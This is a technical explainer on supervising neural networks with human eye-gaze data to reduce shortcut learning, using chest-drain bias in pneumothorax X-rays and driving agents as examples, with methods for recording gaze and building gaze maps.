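# Using human eye gaze to steer neural networks away from spurious features

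## Spurious features and the idea of supervising where a network looks

Gaze supervision trains a neural network on images and a record of where people looked in them. Ordinary supervised training uses only the image and a label, such as the name of an object or a disease. Researchers first added gaze in the hope of needing fewer labels. More recently, they have used it to try to stop networks from basing correct answers on the wrong part of an image.

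The standard example comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which shrinks away from the chest wall when air gets between them. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. An archive of pneumothorax X-rays therefore includes many already treated patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then marked the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing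 and 1 is perfect) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain in the picture and 0.77 without one. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap (0.85 with drains, 0.77 without) in CheXpert, another public collection. Such a gap doesn't quite prove that the network uses the drain, since cases with and without drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) came closer to proving it by showing that a network's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease.

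The clearest demonstration comes from Kina and Petersen (2026). In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, they trained a standard network on X-rays in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three-quarters of the other cases had none. The network's AUROC was 0.995 when every pneumothorax patient in the test images had a drain and no one else did. When this pattern was reversed, its AUROC fell to 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because a network that relies on drains ranks these X-rays backwards. Large pretrained image models did better but were still affected. One was overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about patients without them.

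### Why ordinary training permits it

Training adjusts a network to lower a number called the loss. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the usual loss on one image is $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, where $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $p$ is the probability the network gave to "yes". The formula has no term for where in the image the evidence came from, so using any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss.

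In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 show a pneumothorax. A drain is present in 160 of those 200, matching the 80% above, and in 40 of the other 800 for some other reason. The rule "drain means pneumothorax" is then right on 920 images but misses all 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Only the 80 images that the rule misclassifies give the network an incentive to learn from the lung itself, and a drain is much more conspicuous than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. A test set from the same archive would not reveal the problem, because the rule would score 92% there too.

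Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, called this pattern shortcut learning and illustrated it with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all separate the stars from the moons in that training set, and nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule. More data of the same kind does not help, because it carries the same coincidences. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, described the problem in terms of the training signal,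 which does not favor either of two features that lower the loss equally.

A spurious feature is something in the image that predicts the label in the training data but would stop predicting it if circumstances changed. The drain is one example, and the metal token that one hospital system placed on its X-rays is another. Geirhos and colleagues recount that a pneumonia classifier used the token to identify where a scan came from, and hence how likely pneumonia was. A core feature is something in the image that makes the label correct, so it keeps predicting the label when circumstances change. For pneumothorax, the core feature is the appearance of the lung.

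### What an intervention on the drain would change

In this example, disease changes how the lung looks and also leads to treatment, which puts a drain in the image. Both features are therefore correlated with the disease, but the drain is correlated with it only because someone at the hospital decided to treat the patient.

An intervention means setting a variable by hand instead of observing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) defines it, in a diagram of this kind, as removing the arrows that run into whatever the experimenter sets. Suppose someone digitally edits the archive so that all 1,000 X-rays show a drain. Treatment no longer determines which images show a drain, and the patients' lungs are unchanged. Before the edit, 160 of the 200 patients with a drain had a pneumothorax, or 80%. Afterwards the figure is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%,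 the same as the rate in the whole archive. In the usual notation, $P(\text{disease}\mid\text{drain})=0.8$ but $P(\text{disease}\mid do(\text{drain}))=0.2$. A classifier that relied only on the lung would give each patient the same score before and after the edit, while one that relied only on the drain would now report a pneumothorax in all 1,000 patients.

In diagnosis, the core feature (the lung's appearance) and the spurious one (the drain) are both effects of the disease, not causes of it. Editing a healthy person's X-ray to show a collapsed lung would not make the person ill. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses this kind of edit to test the direction of causation, and calls predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal". The two features differ in whether a change of circumstances can break their link to the disease. Physiology ties the disease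 to the lung's appearance in every hospital, but the link to the drain depends on when patients are X-rayed, and it disappears in an emergency department that X-rays patients before treating them.

The chest drain is a fairly simple case because it is a treatment. Real clinical diagrams are more complicated than three arrows. Inserting a central venous catheter, a line into a large vein, can cause a pneumothorax, so for medical devices in general an arrow may also run from device to disease. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) keeps a pair of opposed arrows in its causal graph, which three lung specialists reviewed, and has users choose the direction that suits their question.

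The same problem takes a slightly different form when a system learns to act by copying people. De Haan and colleagues imagine a network that learns to drive from pictures in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. Here the core features are causes of the driver's behavior. A pedestrian in the road makes the driver brake, but switching the light on by hand does not. This version of the problem is called causal confusion, and a telltale symptom is that the network drives better when the dashboard is hidden, even though it has less information.

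### What a label leaves out

An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 numbers, and the label "pneumothorax" adds a single yes or no. The label does not record where the radiologist found the evidence, perhaps along a thin line where the lung has separated from the chest wall. Location supervision is any training signal that adds this information, whether as a box, an outline or a record of gaze.

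Information about location may help keep classifiers from relying on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that first finds the lungs and then classifies the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well on images with and without chest tubes. The system differed from a plain classifier in several ways, however, so location may not explain the whole result. Drawing boxes and outlines also takes expert time for every image.

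Gaze seems easier to collect because people produce it anyway. A radiologist has to look at an X-ray to label it, and a driver has to look at the road. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) call drivers' gaze "essentially 'free'" in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*. Recording gaze takes little extra time from the expert, but somebody has to buy an eye tracker, calibrate it and be there during the labelling. If radiologists labelled an archive ten years ago without recording their gaze, it can't be recovered. Gaze also shows only where a person looked, not which feature mattered there. A chest drain often lies on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so gaze may not distinguish the two.

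The basic unit of gaze data is the fixation, a pause of the eye on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second. Between fixations the eye makes rapid jumps called saccades, which most of these methods discard or give little weight.

A gaze map turns the fixations into an image-sized grid of numbers that a network can use. Each number records how much people looked at that place in the image. Researchers usually make the map by putting a small blurred spot at each fixation and adding the spots together.

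The network's counterpart is an attribution map, a computed picture that estimates which places in an image influenced the output. For each place, one kind, the class activation map, multiplies the strength of each feature in the network's last convolutional layer by that feature's weight for the class, then sums the results. These maps are coarse, often only 7 by 7 cells. Another method blurs one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes. Biswas and colleagues applied this method to a driving network stopped at a red light and found much of the influence in irrelevant places, such as the base of the traffic light.

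### From fewer labels to fewer shortcuts

Early work on gaze in computer vision did not address spurious features. In 2014, Papadopoulos and colleagues used eye tracking to train object detectors. Their public dataset contains 6,270 everyday images, each with gaze data from five people. In 2017, Karessli and colleagues used gaze to help classify kinds of objects for which a model had no training examples, but their method also needed gaze at test time. Wang and colleagues published a method the same year that needed gaze only during training.

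Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues brought a simple form of the idea to ordinary neural networks in a 2019 workshop paper, *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*. By "observational supervision" they meant learning from signals that a labeller produces while working. They added a term to the loss that grows as the network's class activation map departs from the human gaze map. This was meant to reduce the number of labelled images needed, and it did so on the 2014 dataset. They left the question of whether gaze could make networks more robust for later work. In 2021 Saab, Hooper and colleagues, in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, recorded radiologists reading X-rays for pneumothorax, the disease in the drain example. Their aim was still to reduce labelling effort, and they mostly used summary statistics, such as how many regions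 a reader looked at, which don't specify where a network should look.

The interest in spurious features came from game playing. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, trained networks to play Atari games from human demonstrations and penalized them for ignoring places where the player had looked. In one experiment they printed the player's previous action on the screen, a misleading cue that de Haan and colleagues had devised, and found that gaze reduced the harm it caused but did not eliminate it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, explicitly addressed shortcuts in medical images. Their attribution maps showed a standard network relying on the empty background of mammograms, and they masked out parts of the image that a radiologist had not looked at. Biswas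 and colleagues applied a similar approach to driving. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, covered both games and driving, and *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) addressed shortcuts in general image classification. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) applied the idea to vision-language models and got its best results by treating gaze as a loose guide.

Anyone using gaze on something like the drain problem, or judging a claim that it worked, has to answer three questions. The first is whether gaze marks the core features. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume for their analysis that changing only the spurious features would not change where the person looks, but they admit that this sometimes fails. A radiologist may well look at a drain, if only to check its position. The second is whether training on gaze changes what the network uses. An attribution map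 is an estimate, and it could come to resemble the gaze map while the diagnosis still depended on the drain. The third is whether the improvement survives a shifted test set, where drains no longer go with the disease as they did in training. A better score on more X-rays from the same archive wouldn't show this, because the drain is still a good clue there.

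## When human gaze marks the causal part of an image

Gaze invariance is the assumption that changing only the spurious features in an image would not change where a person looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use it to prove that, under certain conditions, a network that has learned to predict gaze will ignore spurious features. Real gaze data never fully meet those conditions, but the proof shows what has to be at least roughly true before gaze can help.

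### The proof

Banayeeanzade and colleagues study imitation learning, where a network learns to act by copying a person, but their argument also applies to diagnosis. They divide the factors behind an image into two sets. The set $S$ contains everything a good decision depends on, such as the state of a traffic light. The set $T$ contains everything else, including things that merely accompany the right decision, such as a brake light on the dashboard. Core features belong to $S$ and spurious features to $T$.

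Let $\pi(o)$ be the action that the network chooses when it receives image $o$. The network is robust if, for any values $a$, $b$ and $b'$,

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(S=a,T=b))=P(\pi(o)\mid do(S=a,T=b')).$$

In the driving example, if someone set the traffic light to red and then switched the dashboard light on or off by hand, the network would behave the same way. Recordings of ordinary driving can't test this, because the two lights change together in them.

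Gaze invariance is the same equation with the person's gaze map $g$ in place of the network's action:

$$P(g\mid do(S=a,T=b))=P(g\mid do(S=a,T=b')).$$

The proof connects the gaze map to the action by splitting the network in two. An encoder $\psi$ turns the image into internal features, and a smaller network $f$ turns those features into an action, so $\pi(o)=f(\psi(o))$. A gaze predictor $\phi$ calculates a gaze map from the same features. Proposition 1 is that the network is robust if gaze invariance holds, if the predictor reproduces the person's gaze map exactly, and if $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that one could recover the features exactly from the gaze map.

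If $\phi$ is invertible, we can calculate the action from the gaze map $g$ alone by recovering the features and feeding them to $f$, so $\pi(o)=f(\phi^{-1}(g))$. Therefore, if changes to $T$ don't affect the gaze map, they don't affect the action either.

### Gaps in the proof

The argument depends mainly on invertibility, which is an odd requirement because it means that the network's features contain only the information in the gaze map. A gaze map records that a driver looked at the traffic light, but not whether the light was red. If drivers look at red and green lights in the same way, a network that met the condition would lack the information it needs to stop at the right time.

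Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that $\phi$ will not be invertible in practice, because an encoder that kept only what predicts gaze would be robust but would act badly, and a useful network needs more features. They also point out that a network that always gives the same output is robust by their definition, so robustness is worth having only in a network that also makes good decisions.

In practice, the gaze predictor averages the absolute strength of all the features at each place. Suppose an encoder has two features, one that responds to red and one that responds to green. At a red light their strengths might be 3 and 1, and at a green light 1 and 3. The average is 2 both times, so the gaze map stays the same even though the features distinguish the two lights. But a feature that responds to something irrelevant in the same place could also leave the average unchanged, so the proposition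 no longer rules out spurious features. It is better read as the motivation for training on gaze than as a guarantee about the result.

Predicted gaze also cannot match real gaze exactly. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), a review of research on how experts read scans, notes that the sequence of fixations tends to differ substantially each time someone views an image. A network given only the image can therefore at best predict an average.

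Gaze invariance is also an imperfect test of whether gaze is useful. Someone who always stares at the middle of the screen satisfies it perfectly, but their gaze gives no information about where the evidence is. On the other hand, a radiologist who notices a chest drain may search that side of the chest more carefully and find the edge of the collapsed lung. The drain changed where the radiologist looked, so gaze invariance fails, but the gaze still landed on the core feature. In practice, the shares of gaze that land on core and spurious features matter more.

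### How much gaze lands on the evidence

Biswas and colleagues make the weaker claim that the pixels a driver looks at are "a noisy approximation of the causal pixels". They assume that drivers look at what they believe matters for the decision, and drivers can be wrong. The noise probably makes the trained network drive worse. When they replaced real gaze with artificial gaze, which a program aimed at objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights, the resulting network drove somewhat better. But the two networks also learned from different driving recordings, so the gaze may not explain the whole difference.

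A model of visual search from Saab and colleagues gives a rough idea of how noisy gaze might be. They treat a radiologist's search as a series of random visits to the $p$ regions of an image. Looking at region $i$ brings a reward $Q_i$, and the probability of visiting it is

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{\exp(Q_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{p}\exp(Q_j)}.$$

All normal regions have the reward $Q_{no}$ and all abnormal regions have the higher reward $Q_{ab}$. Let $z=Q_{ab}-Q_{no}$ be the difference, and let $s$ be the fraction of regions that are abnormal. (Saab and colleagues call this fraction "sparsity", although a smaller value means that the abnormality is sparser.) Each abnormal region then gets $e^z$ times as many visits as a normal one. Adding up all the abnormal regions gives their share of the visits:

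$$\frac{s\,e^{z}}{s\,e^{z}+1-s}.$$

For pneumothorax, Saab and colleagues estimate that $s$ is 0.07 and the "attention gap" is 1.5. For brain metastases, which are cancers that have spread to the brain, they estimate 0.03 and 6.5. If the attention gap is $z$, then $se^z/(se^z+1-s)$ for pneumothorax is $0.31/(0.31+0.93)$, or about 25%, because $se^z$ is $0.07\times4.48=0.31$. For metastases, the same formula gives about 95%.

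The paper defines the attention gap only informally and never equates it with $z$. The natural reading is the reward difference, but the number could also be the ratio $e^z$, which is how many times more often an abnormal region gets a visit than a normal one. The ratio would give much lower shares.

| | Pneumothorax on X-ray | Brain metastases on MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal fraction of the image ($s$) | 7% | 3% |
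| Estimated attention gap | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Share of visits to abnormal regions, if the gap is the reward difference | 25% | 95% |
| The same share, if the gap is the visit ratio | 10% | 17% |

All of these shares come from the model, not from measurements of where radiologists looked. Both readings still rank metastases higher, which fits their finding that summary statistics of gaze separated diseased from healthy images better for metastases (AUROC 0.93) than for pneumothorax (0.80).

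Even on the more favorable reading, only a quarter of the gaze visits to a pneumothorax X-ray land on the pneumothorax. But that quarter falls on 7% of the image, which is 3.6 times what an even spread would give. A network can learn from a tendency of that size, as long as the remaining visits are thinly scattered.

A drain makes this less likely. If we extend the model so that a drain covers another 5% of the image and is as rewarding to look at as the pneumothorax, the pneumothorax now gets 22% of the visits and the drain gets 16%. Without the drain, that 5% of the image would get 4%. The two features are equally prominent in the gaze map relative to their size, so training a network to match the map doesn't push it to rely on the pneumothorax rather than the drain.

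### Places that people look at but do not use

Radiologists look at drains because they are conspicuous and because they have to check them. *Using Goal-Incidental Attributes to Assess the Relationship Between Selective Attention and Attribute Centrality* (Chin-Parker, 2025) reports an experiment that is relevant to the second reason. Students handled plastic "keys" that differed in the shape of the head and interior. Before and after handling them, they judged whether pairs of pictured keys were the same while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

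In the first version, only one of the two shapes determined which board a key would fit. Students who had needed the head shape roughly doubled the time they spent looking at it, while the other students' looking time didn't change. In the second version, everyone needed the head shape to choose a board and then had to push a tool through the interior. For 28 students, the interior shape determined which tool would fit. For the other 36, either tool would fit, so they had to look at the interior to steer the tool but not to choose it. Gaze shifted in the same way in both groups. Yet in earlier experiments with these tasks, Chin-Parker and colleagues had found that when people sorted the objects or judged their similarity, they gave more weight to shapes that had determined a choice.

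A radiologist who checks a drain is in much the same position as those 36 students. The comparison is loose because the study used plastic keys rather than X-rays, and with only 64 people it could have missed a modest difference. Participants also looked mostly at the interior from the start, perhaps just because it was in the middle. Chin-Parker suggests that people may look at something again simply because they had to look at it before. If so, a radiologist who checks tubes all day might keep looking at them even in a study concerned only with pneumothorax.

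A reader who follows a routine will also look at some places whatever they contain. *Systematic viewing in radiology*, for example, describes an experiment that taught one group of participants to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) says that fatigue and habit can also cause clinically meaningless fixations. Agreement between readers doesn't show that they are looking at the evidence either. *Seeing through experts' eyes* compared the gaze of five radiologists on each of 41 chest X-rays and found similar patterns, with the longest viewing times in the central quarter of the image, over the lungs and heart. The radiologists' shared training and the anatomy common to chest X-rays could produce that agreement even if the images showed no disease.

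People can also look straight at something and not notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules (small growths). The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them missed it, but eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Their gaze maps would have marked the gorilla as a place of interest.

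The evidence is mixed on whether experts filter out irrelevant things better than novices, which would be a reason to trust their gaze more. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large, irrelevant gorilla in a print. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 earlier studies with 1,153 participants and found a slight difference in the other direction. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, but the results were also consistent with no difference.

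Missed diagnoses cause a more awkward problem, because radiologists often look at the abnormalities they fail to report. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a study by Kundel and Nodine of nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. The radiologists had never looked at about 30% of them, had looked at another 25% for less than 600 milliseconds, and had looked at the remaining 45% for longer. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports a different study, in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. If the radiologist's verdict becomes the training label, an image with a nodule that the radiologist looked at but missed trains the network to focus on the nodule and predict "healthy".

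Discarding short fixations helps with some of this. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, radiologists made 50% to 80% of their decisions to pass over a healthy spot within the first second of looking at it, while 80% of their decisions to report something took more than three seconds. But they also looked for an average of 3.10 seconds at the nodules they saw and still missed, so a long look doesn't mean that the radiologist used that part of the image. Different abnormalities also take different amounts of time to recognize, which makes any single cut-off unreliable.

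### Evidence that people use without looking at it

An eye tracker records where the eye points, but people also take in information from the surrounding area. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searching for faint lung nodules were most effective within 3.5 degrees of the point they were looking at. In another, which flashed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees away. At 65 cm from the screen, a radius of 3.5 degrees makes a circle about 8 cm wide, or about 5.5% of an X-ray 30 cm square. The area grows for larger targets, so a radiologist could easily notice a drain without fixating on it.

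A gaze map can therefore leave out evidence that the person used, so a map with no fixations on the drain doesn't prove that the drain didn't influence the diagnosis. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that drivers use peripheral vision too, but think drivers are unlikely to monitor something important by peripheral vision alone.

Experts add to the problem because they look at less of the image as they gain experience. In one study that Wu and Wolfe describe, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Although this search is efficient, a gaze map would mark the locations of the other 25% as unimportant, and a training method that penalizes a network for using those locations would teach it to overlook those nodules too.

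Sometimes the answer depends on something being absent. Wu and Wolfe give the example of looking for a pepper grinder that isn't in the kitchen. Someone who knows the kitchen will check the counters and shelves but not the floor, and no single spot shows that the grinder is missing. Similarly, no single region of a healthy X-ray shows that it is healthy. In the search model, an image with no abnormal regions has the same reward everywhere, so the visits are spread evenly and no region stands out as evidence.

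Such images are usually the majority. In the pneumothorax collection that Saab and colleagues used, 78% of the X-rays showed no pneumothorax. The gaze map of one of these X-rays records a search that found nothing, and it may well be densest at a harmless spot that briefly looked suspicious. A network that had to use only that spot could not rule out a pneumothorax elsewhere.

Other evidence isn't located in any one part of the image. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so the evidence is a relation between distant points. Biswas and colleagues mention lighting, which affects how one should drive but doesn't belong to any group of pixels. In control tasks, the misleading clue may also come from the recent past, since someone who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't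 designed for that kind of causal confusion.

Finally, people also rely on context. The pepper grinder search works because of what the person has learned about kitchens, and a radiologist has learned that drains and pneumothoraces go together. Gaze reflects these learned associations as well as the evidence. If a radiologist's diagnoses depend partly on the drain, copying the radiologist's gaze may teach the network the same dependence.

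### One place, several properties

In every case so far, gaze gives a wrong or incomplete location. Gaze can also give exactly the right location and still not help. Suppose every 7 in a collection of handwritten digits is red and every other digit is blue. People asked to name the digits will look at the digits, and changing the colors wouldn't move their eyes. Gaze invariance therefore holds, and every fixation lands on the core feature, the digit's shape. But a network that matches the gaze map perfectly can still identify a 7 by its color, because the color is in the same place as the shape.

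Proposition 1 excludes this case only through invertibility. If a network's features contained only the information in the gaze map, it couldn't use the color, but it also couldn't use any detail of the shape that the gaze map leaves out. Once the network has enough information to read the digit, the gaze map doesn't specify which property of the digit's pixels to use.

People choose which features to attend to where they look, but the eye tracker doesn't record that choice. Hults and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched moving black and white shapes. When people tracked the black shapes and ignored the white ones, they noticed an unexpected dark gray object more often than a light gray one. The pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes, so they were selecting by brightness as well as by place. Two people could therefore fixate on the same spot for the same length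 of time and take different information from it.

Gaze can therefore help show where the evidence is, but not which property there matters. It can help when a drain runs well clear of the lung's edge. Location is only part of the problem when the drain crosses that edge, or when two hospitals' X-ray machines differ in contrast or grain, which affects the lung along with everything else. In such cases, the training data need to vary the property itself, for example by recoloring the digits at random.

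### What to check before recording gaze

A pilot study with a few dozen images and a handful of readers can reveal most of these problems before anyone pays for a full dataset.

1. Check that the core and spurious features are in different places. This needs no eye tracker. Outline both features on a sample of images and measure the distance between them, allowing for the few degrees around each fixation that a person can take in. The network's own resolution matters as well. An attribution map of 7 by 7 cells on a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide, and it can't separate two features in the same cell.

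2. Have people do the same task as the network. Thompson, Shields and Bonnen (2026), in *Real-world gaze is structured by task*, studied recordings of 56 people across hundreds of everyday tasks and came to the conclusion in their title. Watching is a partial substitute for doing. In simulated surgery, *Data-centric Design of Learning-based Surgical Gaze Perception Models in Multi-Task Simulation* (2026) found that models trained on the gaze of people who only watched could predict much, but not all, of where people looked while operating. For the drain problem, the narrowest question is probably the best one. A radiologist who has to report every abnormality has a good reason to inspect the drain, while one who has to answer only "pneumothorax or not?" has less.

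3. Measure how much gaze each feature gets for its size. Divide the core feature's share of viewing time by its share of the image, then do the same for the spurious feature. The pneumothorax figures above, on the favorable reading, give 3.6 for the core feature. If the drain's number is about as high, the gaze map won't steer a network away from it.

4. Test gaze invariance directly by editing the images. Show some readers an X-ray with a drain and others the same X-ray with the drain digitally removed, and compare how long they look at the lung's edge. Two readers will differ even on identical images, so the comparison needs that ordinary variation as a baseline. If gaze does move, find out where it goes. A drain that draws attention to the collapsed lung does less harm than one that holds attention itself.

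5. Check whether the readers fall for the spurious feature. If they miss many more pneumothoraces when there is no drain, after allowing for how large each collapse is, their gaze may reflect the same shortcut that the network is supposed to unlearn.

6. Decide what to do with images whose label means that something is absent. One option is to use gaze only for images with a positive finding and let the network look anywhere in the rest. That has a risk of its own if the spurious feature is common in the images without gaze, because nothing then discourages the network from using it there.

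## Recording gaze and turning it into a training target

An eye tracker produces a long list of screen positions, which researchers have to turn into a gaze map for training. How they do this determines whether the map still separates a lesion from the tissue beside it.

### Recording a session

As in the pilot study, the viewers should do the same task as the network. Free-viewing data, recorded while people look at pictures with no question to answer, is easier to collect but mostly shows what catches the eye.

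Wong, Isik and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVaLM*, had 16 radiologists view the same 60 chest X-rays twice, half of which were AI-generated. The radiologists averaged 75.5 fixations in 26.5 seconds per image when describing the findings, and 26.8 fixations in 8.9 seconds when only deciding whether the image was real. The real-or-fake task always came second, so familiarity with the images may explain some of the difference.

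The next step is calibration, which matches the eye's position in the tracker's camera to a position on the screen. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a good procedure in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, for which they recorded five radiologists dictating reports on chest X-rays. To calibrate the tracker, each radiologist looked at 13 targets spread over the screen. In the main phase, the team accepted a calibration only if the average error was below 0.6 degrees of visual angle and the largest error was below 1.5 degrees. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. They recalibrated every 25 X-rays and after every break, and the average error was 0.44 degrees.

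The error is also worth checking during the session. In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) mixed 59 images of a single white dot in with the X-rays. The recorded gaze missed the dot by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 pixels vertically.

The software also has to log how the image is displayed, because zooming or scrolling changes which part of it lies under each screen position. It then separates fixations from saccades by speed. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues set the threshold at 35 degrees per second, with further limits on acceleration and distance. The average saccade during diagnosis in GazeVaLM covered 6.4 degrees at 159 degrees per second, so it lasted about 40 milliseconds. A tracker records 40 points during such a saccade at 1,000 samples per second, but only two or three at 60 samples per second.

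Finally, researchers have to discard bad recordings. The REFLACX team dropped any recording in which the tracker lost the eye for more than three seconds at a stretch or more than 15% of the time. Counting a few other exclusions, such as unfinished dictations, they discarded 60 recordings and kept 3,032. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also discarded games and drives in which the player was distracted or performed badly. Strict rules can skew the sample. For instance, bifocals often spoil calibration, so the rules may exclude older readers more often.

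### From fixations to a grid

The blurred spot at each fixation is usually a Gaussian blob, a smooth round bump, so the gaze map is

$$M(x)=\sum_i t_i\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of fixation $i$, $t_i$ is its duration and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blob. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues use a $\sigma$ of one degree to allow for measurement error.

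The next step is to normalize the map. Dividing by the largest value puts every map between 0 and 1, but it hides how concentrated the gaze was. The map for a healthy X-ray that the reader skimmed evenly peaks at 1, just like the map for one where the reader stared at a single nodule. Dividing by the sum keeps that information, because evenly spread gaze then produces low values everywhere.

The last step shrinks the map to the network's grid by taking the average or the maximum within each cell. Averaging can nearly erase a small peak, while taking the maximum keeps it but spreads it over the whole cell.

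### A worked example

A 23.8-inch screen with 1920 by 1080 pixels is 52.7 cm wide, so it has 36.4 pixels per centimetre. At a viewing distance of 65 cm, one degree of visual angle covers $2\times65\times\tan(0.5^\circ)=1.13$ cm, or 41 pixels.

A lung nodule 1 cm across on this screen has its edge 0.44 degrees from its centre. If the reader looks at the centre and the tracker makes no error, a blob with a $\sigma$ of one degree puts 9% of its weight on the nodule, while one with a $\sigma$ of 0.25 degrees puts 79% there.

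The narrow blob is better only if the tracker is accurate. In *GazeXPErT*, Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured an average error of 1.18 degrees while readers selected tumors in scans they were scrolling through. Some of that error doesn't come from the tracker, since readers can select a tumor without looking at its exact centre. The table shows the map's height at the nodule's centre, as a share of the map's peak, for different errors.

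| Distance between recorded gaze and nodule centre | $\sigma$ = 1° | $\sigma$ = 0.25° |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.44° (average calibration error in REFLACX) | 91% | 21% |
| 1.18° (average error in GazeXPErT) | 50% | under 0.01% |

With the largest error, the recorded fixation lands 1.3 cm from the nodule's centre, in healthy tissue. The narrow blob then misses the nodule almost completely, and the wide one marks healthy tissue twice as strongly as the nodule. More fixations would help average out random errors but would not correct a constant offset.

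Wide blobs also merge nearby features. Two equal Gaussian blobs form a single peak when their centres are no more than $2\sigma$ apart. With a $\sigma$ of one degree, a drain and a lung edge within 2.3 cm of each other on this screen would look like one feature.

The network's grid may be even coarser. If the X-ray fills the height of the screen, each cell in a 7 by 7 grid is 3.7 degrees wide, and the nodule fills about 4% of a cell. Cells in a 32 by 32 grid are 0.8 degrees wide, so the blob and the tracker limit the precision instead.

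### Two published constructions

In a game or a drive, the picture changes many times a second, so a single frame comes with very little gaze. In GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore add gaze from the frames before and after:

$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\big([x_{i+j},y_{i+j}],\,\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big).$$

Each $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian blob centred on the gaze position $j$ frames away. The number $\alpha$ makes distant frames count for less, $\beta$ makes their blobs wider, and $\gamma$ is the width for the current frame. The formula includes past gaze because players remember what they have just seen, and future gaze because the eye often moves to objects that are about to matter. Future gaze is available because training happens after the game is over.

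For Atari games, they set $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.99$ and $\gamma=15$. Gaze from five frames away has a weight of $0.7^5=0.17$, but its blob is only 5% wider, so the fading matters much more than the widening. The formula also removes the need to detect saccades, because a spot the eye stays on from five frames before to five frames after gets a total weight of 4.9, while a spot it crosses in one neighboring frame gets 0.7.

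These blobs are large, with a $\sigma$ of about 4.7 degrees if $\gamma$ is measured in pixels of the recorded 84 by 84 image and the game fills the height of the screen in the worked example.

Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, work with still chest X-rays and give each fixation its own radius:

$$r=50+\frac{\tau d}{10}\ \text{pixels},$$

where $\tau$ is the duration, limited to 150–300 milliseconds, and $d$ is the pupil's diameter, limited to 2.5–5 mm. A fixation of 400 milliseconds with a 4 mm pupil counts as 300 milliseconds, so its radius is $50+300\times4/10=170$ pixels.

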